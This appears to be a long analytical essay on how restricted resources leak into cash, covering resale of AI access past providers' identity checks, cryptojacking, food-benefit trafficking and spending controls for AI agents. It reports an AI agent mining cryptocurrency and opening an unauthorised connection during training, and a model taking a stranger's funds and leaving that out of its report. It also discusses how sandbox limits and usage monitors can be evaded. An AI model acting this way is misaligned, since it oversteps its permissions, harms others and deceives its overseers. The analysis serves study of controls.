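The first three rows fit the suspicion that resellers substitute cheaper models. In the last two, customers seem to have received a newer or larger model than they ordered. So when a model fails the fingerprint test, its label is probably wrong, but the buyer isn't always worse off.

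Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score on the medical questions fell sharply, passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers. Qian cites that score as evidence of model swapping, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers supplied the real model and reduced or switched off the reasoning it does before answering. Doing so would save money and would not show up in a check of the model's identity.

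Customers often cannot tell from ordinary use that a reseller has swapped the model. Official GPT-4o mini scored 44.6 percent on a set of difficult science questions, and Qwen2.5-7B, the model that reseller H seems to have put in its place, scored 42.9 percent. The difference appeared only in competition mathematics, where the scores were 14.4 and 3.3 percent. Price did not predict how far accuracy fell, although 24 combinations are too few to rule out a weak relationship. Reseller A charged the full official price for its apparent imitation of GPT-5. The audit included no Claude models, so it does not measure how often relays like those in Qian's account cheat.

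### What each barrier added to the price

Qian's main argument is that each control has produced its own market for evading it. Anthropic's successive restrictions fit this pattern closely.

| Anthropic's requirement | What the trade began to sell |
|---|---|
| A location in a supported country | Relays on servers abroad |
| A foreign phone number | Verification services with foreign numbers |
| A foreign payment card | Virtual cards |
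| No majority owner in an unsupported region (September 2025) | Contracts through shell companies abroad |
| For selected users, an identity document and a live selfie (April 2026) | Stand-in account owners |

According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, Ant Financial and ByteDance allegedly reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services, and Anthropic responded in July by expanding its detection. IANS reports that resellers have set up companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or AWS. Anthropic's updated policy, in force since 12 November, ties access to location and ownership. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that some users lost their accounts after verifying a Chinese passport,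 while others could still use Claude. Two weeks later, *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) described Chinese sellers looking for real people to act as account owners.

Even when resellers can pay someone to evade a control, the control raises their costs, and it makes resale unprofitable if the payment exceeds the profit from an account. Qian cites an earlier black market where iris scans for Worldcoin, a project that registers people by their eyes, sold for less than $30 each. Suppose a reseller pays a stand-in $30 per account, sells usage at a tenth of the official price, and gets usage officially worth $3,000 from a $200 subscription.

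| Resource | Income from resale | Profit without an identity check | Profit with a $30 stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 sign-up credit | $10 | $10 | −$20 |
| $200 subscription | $300 | $100 | $70 |
| $25,000 start-up credit | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,470 |

On these assumptions, the check ends the resale of sign-up credit but barely affects the rest of the market. A provider could therefore get most of the benefit by requiring identification before it grants free credit, without checking paying customers. Resellers might respond by raising their prices, but relays supplied by subscriptions would then undercut those that depend on free credit.

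There is no sign in resale prices so far that identity checks have made access scarce. Qian reported prices of about 10 percent of the official price in the spring, Lenhard found some relays below 6 percent in June, and the October column *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026) again reported 10 percent. These figures come from different samples. Anthropic also checks only selected users, so checking every new account might have a larger effect.

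Stricter checks can also harm people outside the trade. Recruiters look for stand-ins in poorer countries, and Qian warns that a face and documents collected for an AI account can later be used to open a fraudulent bank account in the stand-in's name. The stand-in would then face the legal consequences.

### Spending caps and short-lived keys

Okta recommends that AI companies require a passkey at registration. This is a login credential that stays on the user's device and cannot be copied like a password. Okta has not seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks, and expects them to make mass automated registration too expensive, though it concedes that a determined person could still open an account. Okta sells passkey support and other defences against fake registrations, so it has an interest in this advice. Its fraud data is also weak evidence if most of the targeted services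 did not require passkeys.

Okta also calls permanent API keys "the currency of the gray market" and advises providers to replace them with access tokens that expire quickly. This would reduce the supply of stolen access. According to Unit 42, a transfer station can run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in charges a day. If charges ran at $240,000 a day, a stolen token that expired after an hour would limit the loss to $10,000, provided the thief could not obtain a new one.

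Expiry does much less to stop an operator who controls the account, because the operator can request a new access token every hour. Customers would not notice, since they hold a key to the relay and never receive the provider's credential. Holder binding is also much less effective against such an operator, because it prevents a thief from using a copied credential but doesn't prevent the rightful holder from relaying other people's requests.

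A hard spending cap protects the victim of a theft more reliably, and Willison considers such caps more urgent now that a market can profit from any unprotected connection to a model. A $1,000 cap would have reduced the loss of nearly a million dollars to $1,000. But Unit 42 warns that attackers who steal a developer's full account can remove the cap and switch off the alerts, so someone whose login they do not have must control the cap. A cap does not help with promotional credit, which is already limited to $100.

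Providers could instead remove the price differences that resellers exploit, by offering smaller free credits or setting subscription limits closer to what the same money buys through the API. gogoduck912 describes one part of the relay business collapsing within a week after a provider closed such a gap. These changes would give genuine newcomers less opportunity to try a model, and heavy subscribers would pay more.

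Customers who cannot buy from the provider would still want resellers if the price gaps closed. They might pay a relay the full official rate or more, and a reseller with a legitimate-looking foreign company could serve them at a profit without any free credit. Restricting that trade depends more on governments. China requires AI services to register, and 华尔街见闻 reports that police have detained at least one relay operator, though Qian finds that most small ones escape punishment. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) argues that the United States already has the tools to pursue the resellers, who advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram.

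## Training computers diverted to cryptocurrency mining

Someone with access to computers can earn money by mining cryptocurrency, without needing customers as resellers of model access do. At the end of 2025, a research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported that an AI agent had started mining on the team's training computers without being asked.

### What the team reported

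Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Let It Flow* how they built ROME, an open-source agent that writes and repairs software. They trained its language model partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. For this stage they chose about 2,000 programming tasks from about 60,000 candidates. The agent worked on each task in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could edit files and run commands. It earned a reward only if the finished code passed all the task's tests.

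The training ran on Alibaba Cloud servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from these servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured limit on outgoing traffic, or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs.

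The researchers then compared the times of the alerts with their records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code, and the researchers found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to it. Wang and colleagues concluded that the agent had used GPUs for mining, which slowed the training and raised its cost. In one instance, the agent also opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the company. The agent had not been asked to do these things, and its tasks did not require them.

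In response, the team built a system that plants hazards in ordinary programming tasks, for example by nudging the agent to alter a protected system file as a shortcut. The team then produced examples of agents completing such tasks safely, for use in further training. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, the researchers also placed tighter restrictions on the model. In their own account of the incident, the researchers mention no new restrictions and give no figures on whether the new training data worked.

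### What the evidence supports

Wang and colleagues also do not report how much the agent mined, in which currency, in how many episodes, or who controlled the address that would have received the coins. They analysed their logs statistically but give no counts and quote no log entries.

ROME may not have been the model responsible. The paper describes the incident in a part about preparing training data, and the team noticed it while recording attempts at tasks. The team used several models for this, including a much larger Qwen model and Anthropic's Claude. However, the same passage attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which suggests that ROME was responsible.

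News reports in March 2026 attributed a motive to ROME. Oramas (2026) wrote in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* that ROME had apparently determined that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident with "convergent instrumental goals", which are aims, such as gaining resources, that would help with almost any other aim. Wang and colleagues describe no such reasoning by the agent. They call the behaviour "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use", which is ambiguous because "instrumental" implies that the behaviour served a goal and "side effects" implies that it did not.

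Coins could not help the agent's code pass a test, so the reward gave it no reason to mine, but the reward did not discourage mining either. The team's method gives credit to every step of a successful attempt, with less for earlier steps. If each step gets 95 percent as much credit as the one after it, a mining command ten steps before the end still gets about 60 percent of the full amount. Training could therefore have strengthened a mining habit that happened to accompany working code. This would not explain why the agent first tried mining, and it would not apply if another model did the mining while recording attempts.

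The agent may also have run someone else's mining software without recognising it. The researchers report only that no prompt requested mining, which leaves open what the agent found in the files it worked on. heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* overstates this by claiming that they ruled out prompt injection. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public software projects. If one of them contained a hidden miner, an agent that ran its code would have left a similar record of a tool call followed by mining traffic. In June, *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reported such traps, citing a warning from the Chinese cybersecurity agency CNCERT about malicious extensions for AI agents that trick users into running mining software.

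An outside intruder is a less likely explanation. An intruder's program would normally run whether or not the agent was calling tools, so its traffic would not keep coinciding with the agent's activity. Intruders do target AI systems to mine cryptocurrency, however, and *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes attackers who used such gateways to do so.

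A later incident provides much better evidence of an agent seeking resources for a purpose. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, reports that an OpenAI model had no funds for a coding task that needed money, so it spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet on the task and left this out of its report. The published evidence on the Alibaba incident supports only the narrower conclusion that an agent's actions led to mining that nobody had assigned. To show that the agent was seeking resources, the team would need to publish logs of the agent planning a use for the coins, or at least evidence that the agent could have spent them.

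### Why mining needs no buyer

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin pays computers to compete at guessing. Each miner combines a batch of recent transactions with a trial number and puts them through a fixed formula, hoping for a result below a set target. Nobody knows a better method than trying one number after another, but anyone can check a correct answer with a single calculation. The winner receives new coins. Small miners usually join a pool, which shares its winnings in proportion to the guesses each member contributes. On average, before the pool's fee,

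income = (own guesses ÷ all guesses) × value of coins paid out.

If the network pays out $1 million a day, a miner who makes one guess in a million earns about $1 a day.

The network checks only the miner's answer, not who owns the computer or what the owner meant it for. The miner needs no customer, contract or bank account, and can create an address to receive the coins without anyone's permission. The miner can then send the coins to anyone who accepts them.

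Mining makes computing power unusually easy to convert into money, but the return is poor. Miners with specialised machines and cheap electricity compete for the same coins, and each machine they add reduces everyone else's share. Someone who rents ordinary computers at the list price will normally lose money, so mining on them makes sense mainly for people who are not paying for them.

### Free computers and the cost per dollar mined

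Software-testing services attracted miners long before AI agents did. Programmers use these services to test their code automatically after every change, and many providers give new users a free monthly allowance. The provider agrees to run whatever code the customer supplies, which can include mining software.

In 2022, the security company Sysdig described a cryptocurrency mining campaign it named PURPLEURCHIN, which used more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* compares the campaign to coupon fraud, with free computing power as the coupon and cryptocurrency as the purchase. Sysdig estimated that each account cost GitHub $15 a month and the other providers $7 to $10. If every account used its full allowance, the providers together lost about $21,000 to $29,000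 a month.

The miners would have earned far less than the providers lost. Sysdig calculated that a provider would lose more than $100,000 for each coin mined of the cryptocurrency Monero, which TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining* valued at about $150. At $15 a month per account, $100,000 would cover almost 6,700 monthly GitHub allowances. Each allowance was 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, according to Computing's *Novel PURPLEURCHIN attack uses multiple clouds for cryptojacking*, so mining one coin would take roughly 25 years of computer time, and each account would earn just over 2 cents a month. The group was mining other currencies at the time, so these Monero estimates do not show its actual income.

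Each account earns only about 2 cents a month, so the scheme depends on automation. Unit 42 later found that the group created three to five GitHub accounts a minute. At four a minute, it would create 240 accounts in an hour, which would earn about $5.40 a month in Monero. The group created more than 130,000 accounts across hosting and cloud companies. It also ran up bills it never paid, which gave it more computing power than the free allowances alone.

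*The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) measured the loss in a different setting, where a criminal group called TeamTNT broke into other people's cloud accounts. The group mined at least $8,100 worth of cryptocurrency and left the account owners with bills of more than $430,000.

| Case | Loss | Value mined | Loss per $1 mined | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeamTNT, stolen cloud accounts | $430,000 | $8,100 | $53 | 98.1% |
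| PURPLEURCHIN, free accounts (if mining Monero) | $100,000 | $150 | $667 | 99.85% |

These two losses are not strictly comparable. TeamTNT's victims were customers, whose bills included the cloud companies' profit margin as well as their costs. Sysdig's PURPLEURCHIN figure is an estimate of the provider's cost alone. A later Cloud Security Alliance article about mining on free trials of an AI platform mistakenly attributes the $53 to PURPLEURCHIN. In the newer scheme it describes, each fake account started dozens of virtual computers, each of which earned perhaps a dollar or two before the trial ended.

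Mining is a worse deal than resale for anyone who can choose. At TeamTNT's ratio, $100 of computing power brings in $1.89, while Poison Claude's operators charged $5 to $15 for $100 of model usage. Mining does, however, give computing power some minimum value when it has no buyer. The ratio for the Alibaba agent is unknown because the team published neither the amount mined nor the GPU time lost. If it was similar to TeamTNT's, $1,000 of diverted GPU time would have produced about $19. The team would also have faced a legal risk out of proportion to that sum, since China has banned cryptocurrency mining, as George, Han and Salvo (2026) discuss in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*.

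### Checks on how computers are used

A miner has to receive data from the network and send back answers. It earns nothing in a sandbox that can reach only an approved list of addresses, provided none of them forwards its traffic. However, the miner may keep using computing power even if it cannot deliver its answers. Restricting connections also does not prevent diversions that need no connection of their own. For example, an agent could use the GPUs for a stranger's calculation and include the result in its ordinary output. The list is also hard to keep short because programming agents need to download software from many places.

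The first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from the team's charts of training progress. The alerts identified only the servers, so the researchers needed the agent's own records to find out which episodes had produced the traffic.

Those records also make it possible to compare the work done with the work assigned. GPU use that continues while the agent is only editing a text file is suspicious even if nothing leaves the sandbox. But it is hard to know how much computing a task should take. If a team's use of its 1,000 GPUs normally varies by 5 percent from day to day, an agent that diverted 20 of them would change the total by only 2 percent. Listing the programs that ran would reveal more, but a programming agent constantly writes and runs new ones, so nobody can list the legitimate programs in advance. Wang and colleagues already checked whether the steps in recorded attempts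 fitted the task, but they did so to select good training examples after each attempt had finished, which is too late to prevent the diversion of computing power.

A team can also require proof of the job's output. The tests that determined ROME's reward provided such proof, but they could not detect mining, because code works equally well if the agent mined while writing it. Passing the tests also does not fully prove that the agent did the assigned work correctly. Wang and colleagues found that a "non-negligible fraction" of their expert demonstrations passed the tests despite containing errors.

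Proof of output is more useful when the amount of computing a job needs is predictable. If a verified calculation needs 900 GPU-hours and the team paid for 1,000, someone can ask what happened to the other 100. An agent will often have used the extra hours on failed attempts. One software fault may take ten times as much computing to repair as another that looks similar, so unexplained hours are weak evidence of misuse.

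Companies that offer free computing have fewer options, because customers choose the work and don't owe the provider any particular result. Providers have instead tried to make accounts harder to obtain by requiring CAPTCHAs and credit card details, but PURPLEURCHIN seems to have got past both. A Sysdig researcher told TechTarget that he expected testing services to raise their prices or end their free allowances. Either change would raise costs for programmers who never mined cryptocurrency.

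## Restricted money: food benefits, purchase cards and purpose-bound payments

People whose money can be spent only on food usually need a shop's help to turn it into cash, whereas a cryptocurrency network pays anyone who solves its puzzle. The United States gives low-income households this kind of money through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025), SNAP served an average of 41.7 million people a month in fiscal 2024 and cost more than $100 billion that year.

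### How a shop turns benefits into cash

The household receives monthly benefits on a card that works like a debit card with a PIN. The card pays for most groceries at authorised shops, but not for alcohol, tobacco or soap. *Affidavit Submitted in Support of Criminal Complaint*, by the federal investigator Bucci (2025), states that the government normally pays the shop by bank transfer within two days. The shop can spend that money on anything.

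A dishonest shop can therefore give customers cash in exchange for their benefits. *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a shop that charges $100 to a customer's card and hands over $50 in cash instead of food. The government pays the shop $100, so the shop makes $50. US officials call this trafficking. In an indirect version, the shop pays the customer $50 to use the card and buys $100 of stock with it at another shop, where the purchase looks like an ordinary sale.

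The discount can be much smaller than 50 percent. Dorchester Reporter's *Owners of neighboring Mattapan Square markets charged with SNAP fraud* describes an undercover agent's visit to a small Boston shop in July 2025. The agent picked out about $26 of groceries and exchanged $121 of benefits for a $100 bill, a discount of about 17 percent. The clerk charged the card $147 for both, so the payment record alone could not show how much of the charge was for cash.

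The $21 that the agent gave up went to the Boston shop, so the discount only measures how the two divided the money. Together they turned $121 of food money into $121 they could spend on anything, whereas the cloud miners destroyed almost all the value they took.

Federal rules also list a kind of trafficking that doesn't require a dishonest shop. Someone uses food benefits to buy drinks in returnable containers, throws the drinks away and collects the deposits. If a drink costs $1 including a 10-cent deposit, they lose 90 percent of the benefits' value, far more than they would by exchanging the benefits for cash at a willing shop.

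### How much the shops convert

The latest official estimate of SNAP trafficking covers 2015 to 2017 and comes from *The Extent of Trafficking in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (Wilson, 2021), a study for the Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), which runs SNAP. Under the definition from earlier reports, shops trafficked $1.27 billion a year, or 2.0 percent of benefits. A stricter definition, which excludes shops that FNS expelled for other reasons and shops that later won an appeal, gives $1.02 billion, or 1.6 percent. The Congressional Research Service's summary mixes the two definitions by pairing 1.6 percent with $1.27 billion.

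The rate depends heavily on the kind of shop. These figures use the older definition.

| Type of shop | Benefits spent there per year | Estimated share trafficked |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarkets | $53.8 billion | 0.07% |
| Medium-sized groceries | $1.4 billion | 7.6% |
| Convenience stores | $3.6 billion | 17.9% |
| Small groceries | $0.8 billion | 21.9% |

Small shops of all kinds take about 15 percent of benefits but account for 95 percent of the trafficked money. One likely reason is that the owner of a small shop often works the till and keeps the profit. A supermarket cashier would have to fake a sale of scanned goods and take cash that the employer counts. But Wilson warns that investigators rarely examine supermarkets and that trafficking there is hard to detect, so the supermarket figure is unstable.

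All of these estimates start from shops that officials already suspected. Undercover buyers had tested some, and FNS had picked out others from transaction records. Wilson then weighted the results to match the national mix of shops by type, ownership, benefit sales, and the poverty and population density of the neighbourhood. Weighting can correct for a shortage of supermarkets in the sample, but not for the likelihood that a suspected convenience store is worse than an unsuspected one next door, which would push the estimates up. Undercover buyers also seldom catch shops that buy benefits only from people they know, which pushes the estimates down.

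The estimate also assumes that trafficking made up 90 percent of benefit sales at every small shop caught doing it, and 40 percent at every large one. GAO traced these percentages to conversations with investigators in the 1990s, most of whom thought them too high. FNS had never tested them. If the true share at small shops were 45 percent, the annual total would fall from $1.27 billion to about $0.66 billion.

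FNS estimated that shops trafficked about $1 billion in food benefits a year from 2012 to 2014. GAO found that the appendices to the same report supported estimates from $960 million to $4.7 billion, depending partly on how many suspicious shops had escaped punishment. A random sample of shops would give a better estimate, but FNS expected it to cost $11.5 million to $38 million, compared with about $67,000 for the existing method. Even the higher cost is only 3 percent of the estimated amount that shops traffic each year.

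### Transaction patterns

FNS scores each shop on suspicious patterns in its card transactions. Shops with high scores and enough sales go on a Watch List for staff to review. The system checks for sales that don't fit the shop, and the Boston case had many.

The shop was about 150 square feet, with one till and no barcode scanner or refrigerator. On his first application, in 2021, the owner estimated his monthly sales at $1,110. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Store Owner Admits to Multi-Million-Dollar SNAP Fraud Scheme*, the shop later took $100,000 to $500,000 a month in benefits, while a full-service supermarket in the area took about $82,000. More than 70 percent of the shop's benefit transactions exceeded $95. At $100 each, $300,000 a month would mean 100 sales a day, from a stock that Bucci estimated at a few hundred items. A camera outside recorded nobody leaving with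 bags consistent with purchases that large.

The shop had accepted benefits since September 2021, and FNS inspectors photographed much the same shelves in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors did not charge the owner until December 2025, by which time he had trafficked nearly $7 million. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit almost $400,000 that investigators had seized.

A shop that converts fewer benefits into cash is harder to notice. *East Orange grocery store owner sentenced in $2.2 million food stamp fraud* (Janoski, 2026) describes the owner of a midsize New Jersey grocery who inflated customers' purchases before giving them cash. His scheme took in about $26,000 a month and lasted seven years. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but a shop with many legitimate sales can hide false ones more easily. Pattern checks may therefore limit how much each shop converts but not stop the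 practice.

The same comparison would work for an AI agent's payments. If a data supplier with three small datasets receives 100,000 payments a month from agents, the payer has reason to investigate. But shelf space and queues don't limit how much a supplier of digital goods can sell, and a dishonest one can send each agent a worthless file as evidence of delivery. The payer would have to check whether the file was useful, which is much harder than checking whether shoppers leave with grocery bags.

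Fear of punishment also helps prevent misuse of SNAP benefits. The New Jersey grocer received a 27-month prison sentence. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) announced a three-year sentence for a baker in Fresno, California, who had made millions by buying benefits at a steep discount. Two of his employees also pleaded guilty, so he had needed other people to share the risk. An agent doesn't fear prison, and it can start ten more agents without persuading anyone. Prosecutors can still charge its owner, but only if investigators can connect the owner to the payments.

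SNAP once used paper coupons, which, like bearer credentials, worked for anyone who held them. Wilson suggests that the move to cards may explain why estimated trafficking fell from $811 million a year in 1993 to $241 million in 2002–2005, although the earlier estimate used a narrower definition. Cards require a PIN and leave a record of each sale. The PIN protects a household from thieves but doesn't stop it from selling its benefits. The records are more useful against such sales, and software can easily keep similar records.

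FNS can also restrict which shops take part. In 2018 it told shops they generally had to stock at least 36 food items, up from 12. Excluding all small shops would remove most of the trafficking, but FNS had deliberately admitted shops with little stock because some poor neighbourhoods had few large groceries. A company that lets its agents buy only from a few large suppliers has a milder version of this problem, because the specialist supplier with the best ferry data may not be on the list.

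### Displacement inside the household

A household can also use its benefits to free up cash for other uses without breaking any rule. Suppose it has $1,500 a month in cash, spends $400 of it on food, and starts to receive $200 a month in benefits. It can pay for half of its usual groceries with the card and put the $200 in cash it saves toward rent. As long as it wants at least $200 of food a month, it can buy the same combinations of food and other goods with the benefits as it could with an extra $200 in cash.

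Standard economic theory therefore predicts that the household will treat the benefits as cash. *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (Hastings and Shapiro, 2018) cites estimates that low-income American households spend at most about 10 cents of each extra dollar of cash on food. On that basis, the household would buy $20 more food and use the other $180 to replace cash it already spent on food. Most recipients are in this position. In one survey, 84 percent spent at least as much on food at home as they received in benefits.

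Hastings and Shapiro tested the prediction with the purchase records of nearly half a million regular customers of a large grocery chain from 2006 to 2012. When households began to receive SNAP, they spent about $110 more a month on eligible food, or 50 to 60 cents for each dollar of benefits. At that rate, the household in the example would buy $100 to $120 more food and free only $80 to $100 of its own cash for other uses.

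People often join SNAP because their circumstances have changed, and that change might also affect what they buy. Hastings and Shapiro therefore made two further comparisons. Many households leave SNAP when their eligibility comes up for review, usually after a multiple of six months, so the timing has little to do with that month's grocery needs. Congress also raised benefits in 2008 and 2009 for reasons unrelated to any one household. Both comparisons gave the same range of 50 to 60 cents.

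The study used swings in petrol prices to measure the effect of cash on the same customers. When petrol became more expensive, households had less money left for everything else, but their food spending hardly changed. This agrees with the earlier estimates for cash. The gap between the effects of benefits and cash remained among households whose food spending already exceeded their benefits.

The likely explanation is mental accounting, the habit of earmarking money according to where it came from. At a food pantry in Rhode Island, interviewers asked people how they would spend extra benefits and how they would spend extra cash, and people often gave different answers to the two questions. SNAP recipients also used fewer coupons and bought fewer cheap store-brand products, but only among foods that SNAP covers. They seem to have treated the benefits as food money and felt less need to economise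 on food.

The data come from a single chain, so some of the increase could be spending that households moved from other stores. But Hastings and Shapiro found in other data that joining SNAP is only weakly related to where people shop. Earlier studies gave mixed results. A study of a 2013 benefit cut found an effect of 30 cents per dollar. A study of the original introduction of food stamps found 16 to 32 cents and could not rule out that people treated stamps like cash.

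Displacement is probably much larger than trafficking. Shops redeemed about $65 billion of benefits a year in 2015–2017. If 40 to 50 percent of benefits everywhere replaced food spending from recipients' own money, recipients freed $26 billion to $33 billion a year, more than 20 times the estimate for trafficking. Displacement also avoids the fee that shopkeepers take when they traffic benefits.

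The 50 to 60 cents that went to extra food depended on the human habit of keeping mental accounts. Software that manages one pool of money for a company has no reason to keep such accounts, so an agent would probably come closer to the 10 cents that theory predicts. Tomašev and colleagues note in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agents trained to imitate human decisions may also pick up human biases, but a giver can hardly rely on that. The giver cannot tell from receipts whether the grant replaced money the holder would have spent anyway, and would need to compare total spending on the intended purpose with what it would have been without the grant.

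### Government purchase cards

An employer can demand more paperwork than a food programme can. US government employees buy supplies and small services with purchase cards, which their agencies restrict in several ways.

Payment networks assign each merchant a category code, so a federal agency can have its bank refuse payments to casinos, for example. The code describes only the seller, so a cardholder who may buy printer paper at an electronics shop can also buy a games console there. Each card has a limit per purchase and usually one per month. Federal rules let employees buy most goods without seeking competing offers if the purchase is within a threshold, which rose from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025. The agency has one person make the purchase, another approve it, and someone other than the cardholder confirm that the goods arrived. Auditors later review samples of the records,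 and a 2012 law requires agencies' inspectors general to assess the risks periodically.

A cardholder can get around the limit by splitting a purchase into payments that each fall below it. Suppose an office needs 30 laptops at $800 each, or $24,000 in total. The cardholder buys 15 on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and each $12,000 payment passes the $15,000 check. Federal rules forbid dividing a known need to avoid the threshold. Even if every laptop arrives, the public may lose money because competing suppliers might have charged less. At $720 each, the government would have saved $2,400.

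A bank could add up all payments from one cardholder to one merchant over five days and flag the $24,000. The cardholder could evade this check by using two merchants or asking a colleague to buy half. Adding up the whole office's spending would catch both, but would also flag many innocent purchases. An office that bought 15 laptops on Monday and learned on Tuesday that 15 more people were joining would leave the same records as one that split its order deliberately. Only evidence of what the office knew on Monday would distinguish them. Agents can split payments faster than employees can, and checks on single steps have the same weakness in many areas besides spending.

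GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) measured how often the controls failed. For a statistical sample of transactions from July 2005 to June 2006, GAO asked agencies for evidence that someone had authorised each purchase and that someone independent had received the goods. About 41 percent of transactions failed at least one of these tests. In a second sample, of purchases above $2,500, 48 percent failed. A missing signature does not prove misuse. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) estimated that 22 percent of small purchases in fiscal 2014 lacked complete approval records, but found little evidence of fraud among them. The two reports tested different things, so the lower figure doesn't prove that controls improved.

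The 2008 report also describes a Forest Service employee who embezzled more than $642,000 over six years using convenience checks, which are paper checks drawn on the card account. She made them out to the man she lived with. Because she could choose the payee, she was able to turn money for official expenses into household money without involving a shop or receiving any goods.

A company can copy most of these controls for its agents, and software can reliably require a second approval. Separation of duties is harder to copy. It works among people partly because an approver who signs for a colleague's fraud could lose their job. Agents don't face that risk, and two agents that run on the same model may well make the same mistake if both read the same misleading invoice. The second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as a delivery record that the buying agent cannot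 edit.

### Purpose-bound money in Singapore

Singapore has experimented with attaching the conditions to the money itself. A 2023 technical paper from its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, describes a design called purpose-bound money. The issuer places ordinary digital money inside a wrapper of code that sets who may receive the money, by when, and on what conditions. The holder can pass the wrapped money on if the code allows it. When a payment meets the conditions, the code removes the wrapper and releases the money to the payee. If nobody spends the money in time, the issuer can take it back.

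For example, the wrapper for a food voucher might hold $10 and list the 200 cafés that can accept it. Even if a customer persuaded a phone shop to take the voucher, the code would not release the money. This is stronger than a rule that the cashier has to enforce. It also suits AI agents, because nothing an agent reads can change the list.

Once a café has the $10, though, the condition no longer applies. The café can give the customer $8 in cash instead of food and keep the $10 as ordinary money, just as the Boston shop did. The code checks who the payee is but cannot verify what the customer received.

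The issuer could keep the wrapper on for one more payment, so that the café could spend the $10 only at food wholesalers. But the café also has to pay wages and rent, so it would value the restricted $10 at less than $10 and might refuse it. The restriction could also still be evaded, because the wholesaler would receive ordinary money and could make the same bargain with the café that the café made with the customer. With each added step, evading the restriction requires one more dishonest party, but the money also becomes less useful to every honest one. The design avoids this loss of usefulness by keeping the conditions in the wrapper, so that the money underneath remains acceptable everywhere.

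In 2022, the bank DBS and a government technology team tested vouchers of this kind with a small group of shoppers and merchants, and the merchants received their money immediately. Amazon, the transport and delivery company Grab and the payments firm Fazz worked on a version for online shopping that held the customer's payment until the goods arrived. Trials like these can show that the payments work, but they are poor evidence about trafficking because few people in a small, closely watched trial would try to sell a voucher for cash.

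Withholding payment until the goods are delivered addresses part of the problem, because a shop with no stock has nothing to deliver. It helps only if the person who confirms delivery has no share in the profit, since a customer who wants cash will confirm that groceries arrived even when they didn't. For the same reason, purchase cards need someone independent to receive the goods, and so would payment systems for AI agents that attach the buyer's conditions to the payment.

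### Closed markets for agents

Restrictions can also apply to a whole market of AI agents, which Tomašev and colleagues call a sandbox economy. They use *permeability* to mean how much events inside and outside the market affect each other. They expect a highly permeable version to emerge by default as more agents start to buy and sell with ordinary money, but they would prefer that people choose the boundary deliberately.

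Their main worry is contagion. Automated trading programs are thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. Agents that negotiate thousands of times a second could cause a similar crash too quickly for anyone to intervene. A separate agent currency would help contain such a crash only if regulators controlled its exchange for ordinary money, perhaps with human oversight.

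In one example, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way and receives agent currency in return. It can later pay another assistant to give way on something its own user cares about more. The value stays inside the market as favours between assistants, and nobody needs to exchange it for dollars.

Controls at the exchange can limit how quickly value leaves. Suppose 10,000 agents each hold currency worth $1,000, and each may exchange $20 a day. At most $200,000 of the $10 million total can leave each day, so regulators would have weeks to respond to a crash. Lampson's proposal to limit how much a covert channel can carry works the same way. But a daily limit per agent does little to slow withdrawals if one owner can run 1,000 agents and take out $20,000 a day. The limit would have to apply to owners, and sellers of AI accounts have already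 found ways around similar checks.

People can also trade outside the official exchange. If one user wants the accommodation badly, she can send the other user $50 by bank transfer, and his assistant will give way for a token amount of agent currency. The market's records will show only a cheap, valid trade. During a crash, anyone who could not wait for the daily limit would sell agent currency privately at a discount, as some SNAP recipients do with their benefits. These side deals require two people who trust each other or a broker who serves both. The effort of arranging them by hand may keep them rare, but agents could arrange them in seconds.

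Tomašev and colleagues also point out that no single company or government can set the boundary's permeability, because it results from everyone's combined choices. If one large platform lets agents exchange their currency freely, users who want cash will move there, and stricter platforms will lose business. Agents can also carry value across the boundary without exchanging currency. For example, an agent can spend its balance on computing power and use that power to write a report for a paying client, which turns agent currency into ordinary income.

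## Agent budgets and the access they can buy

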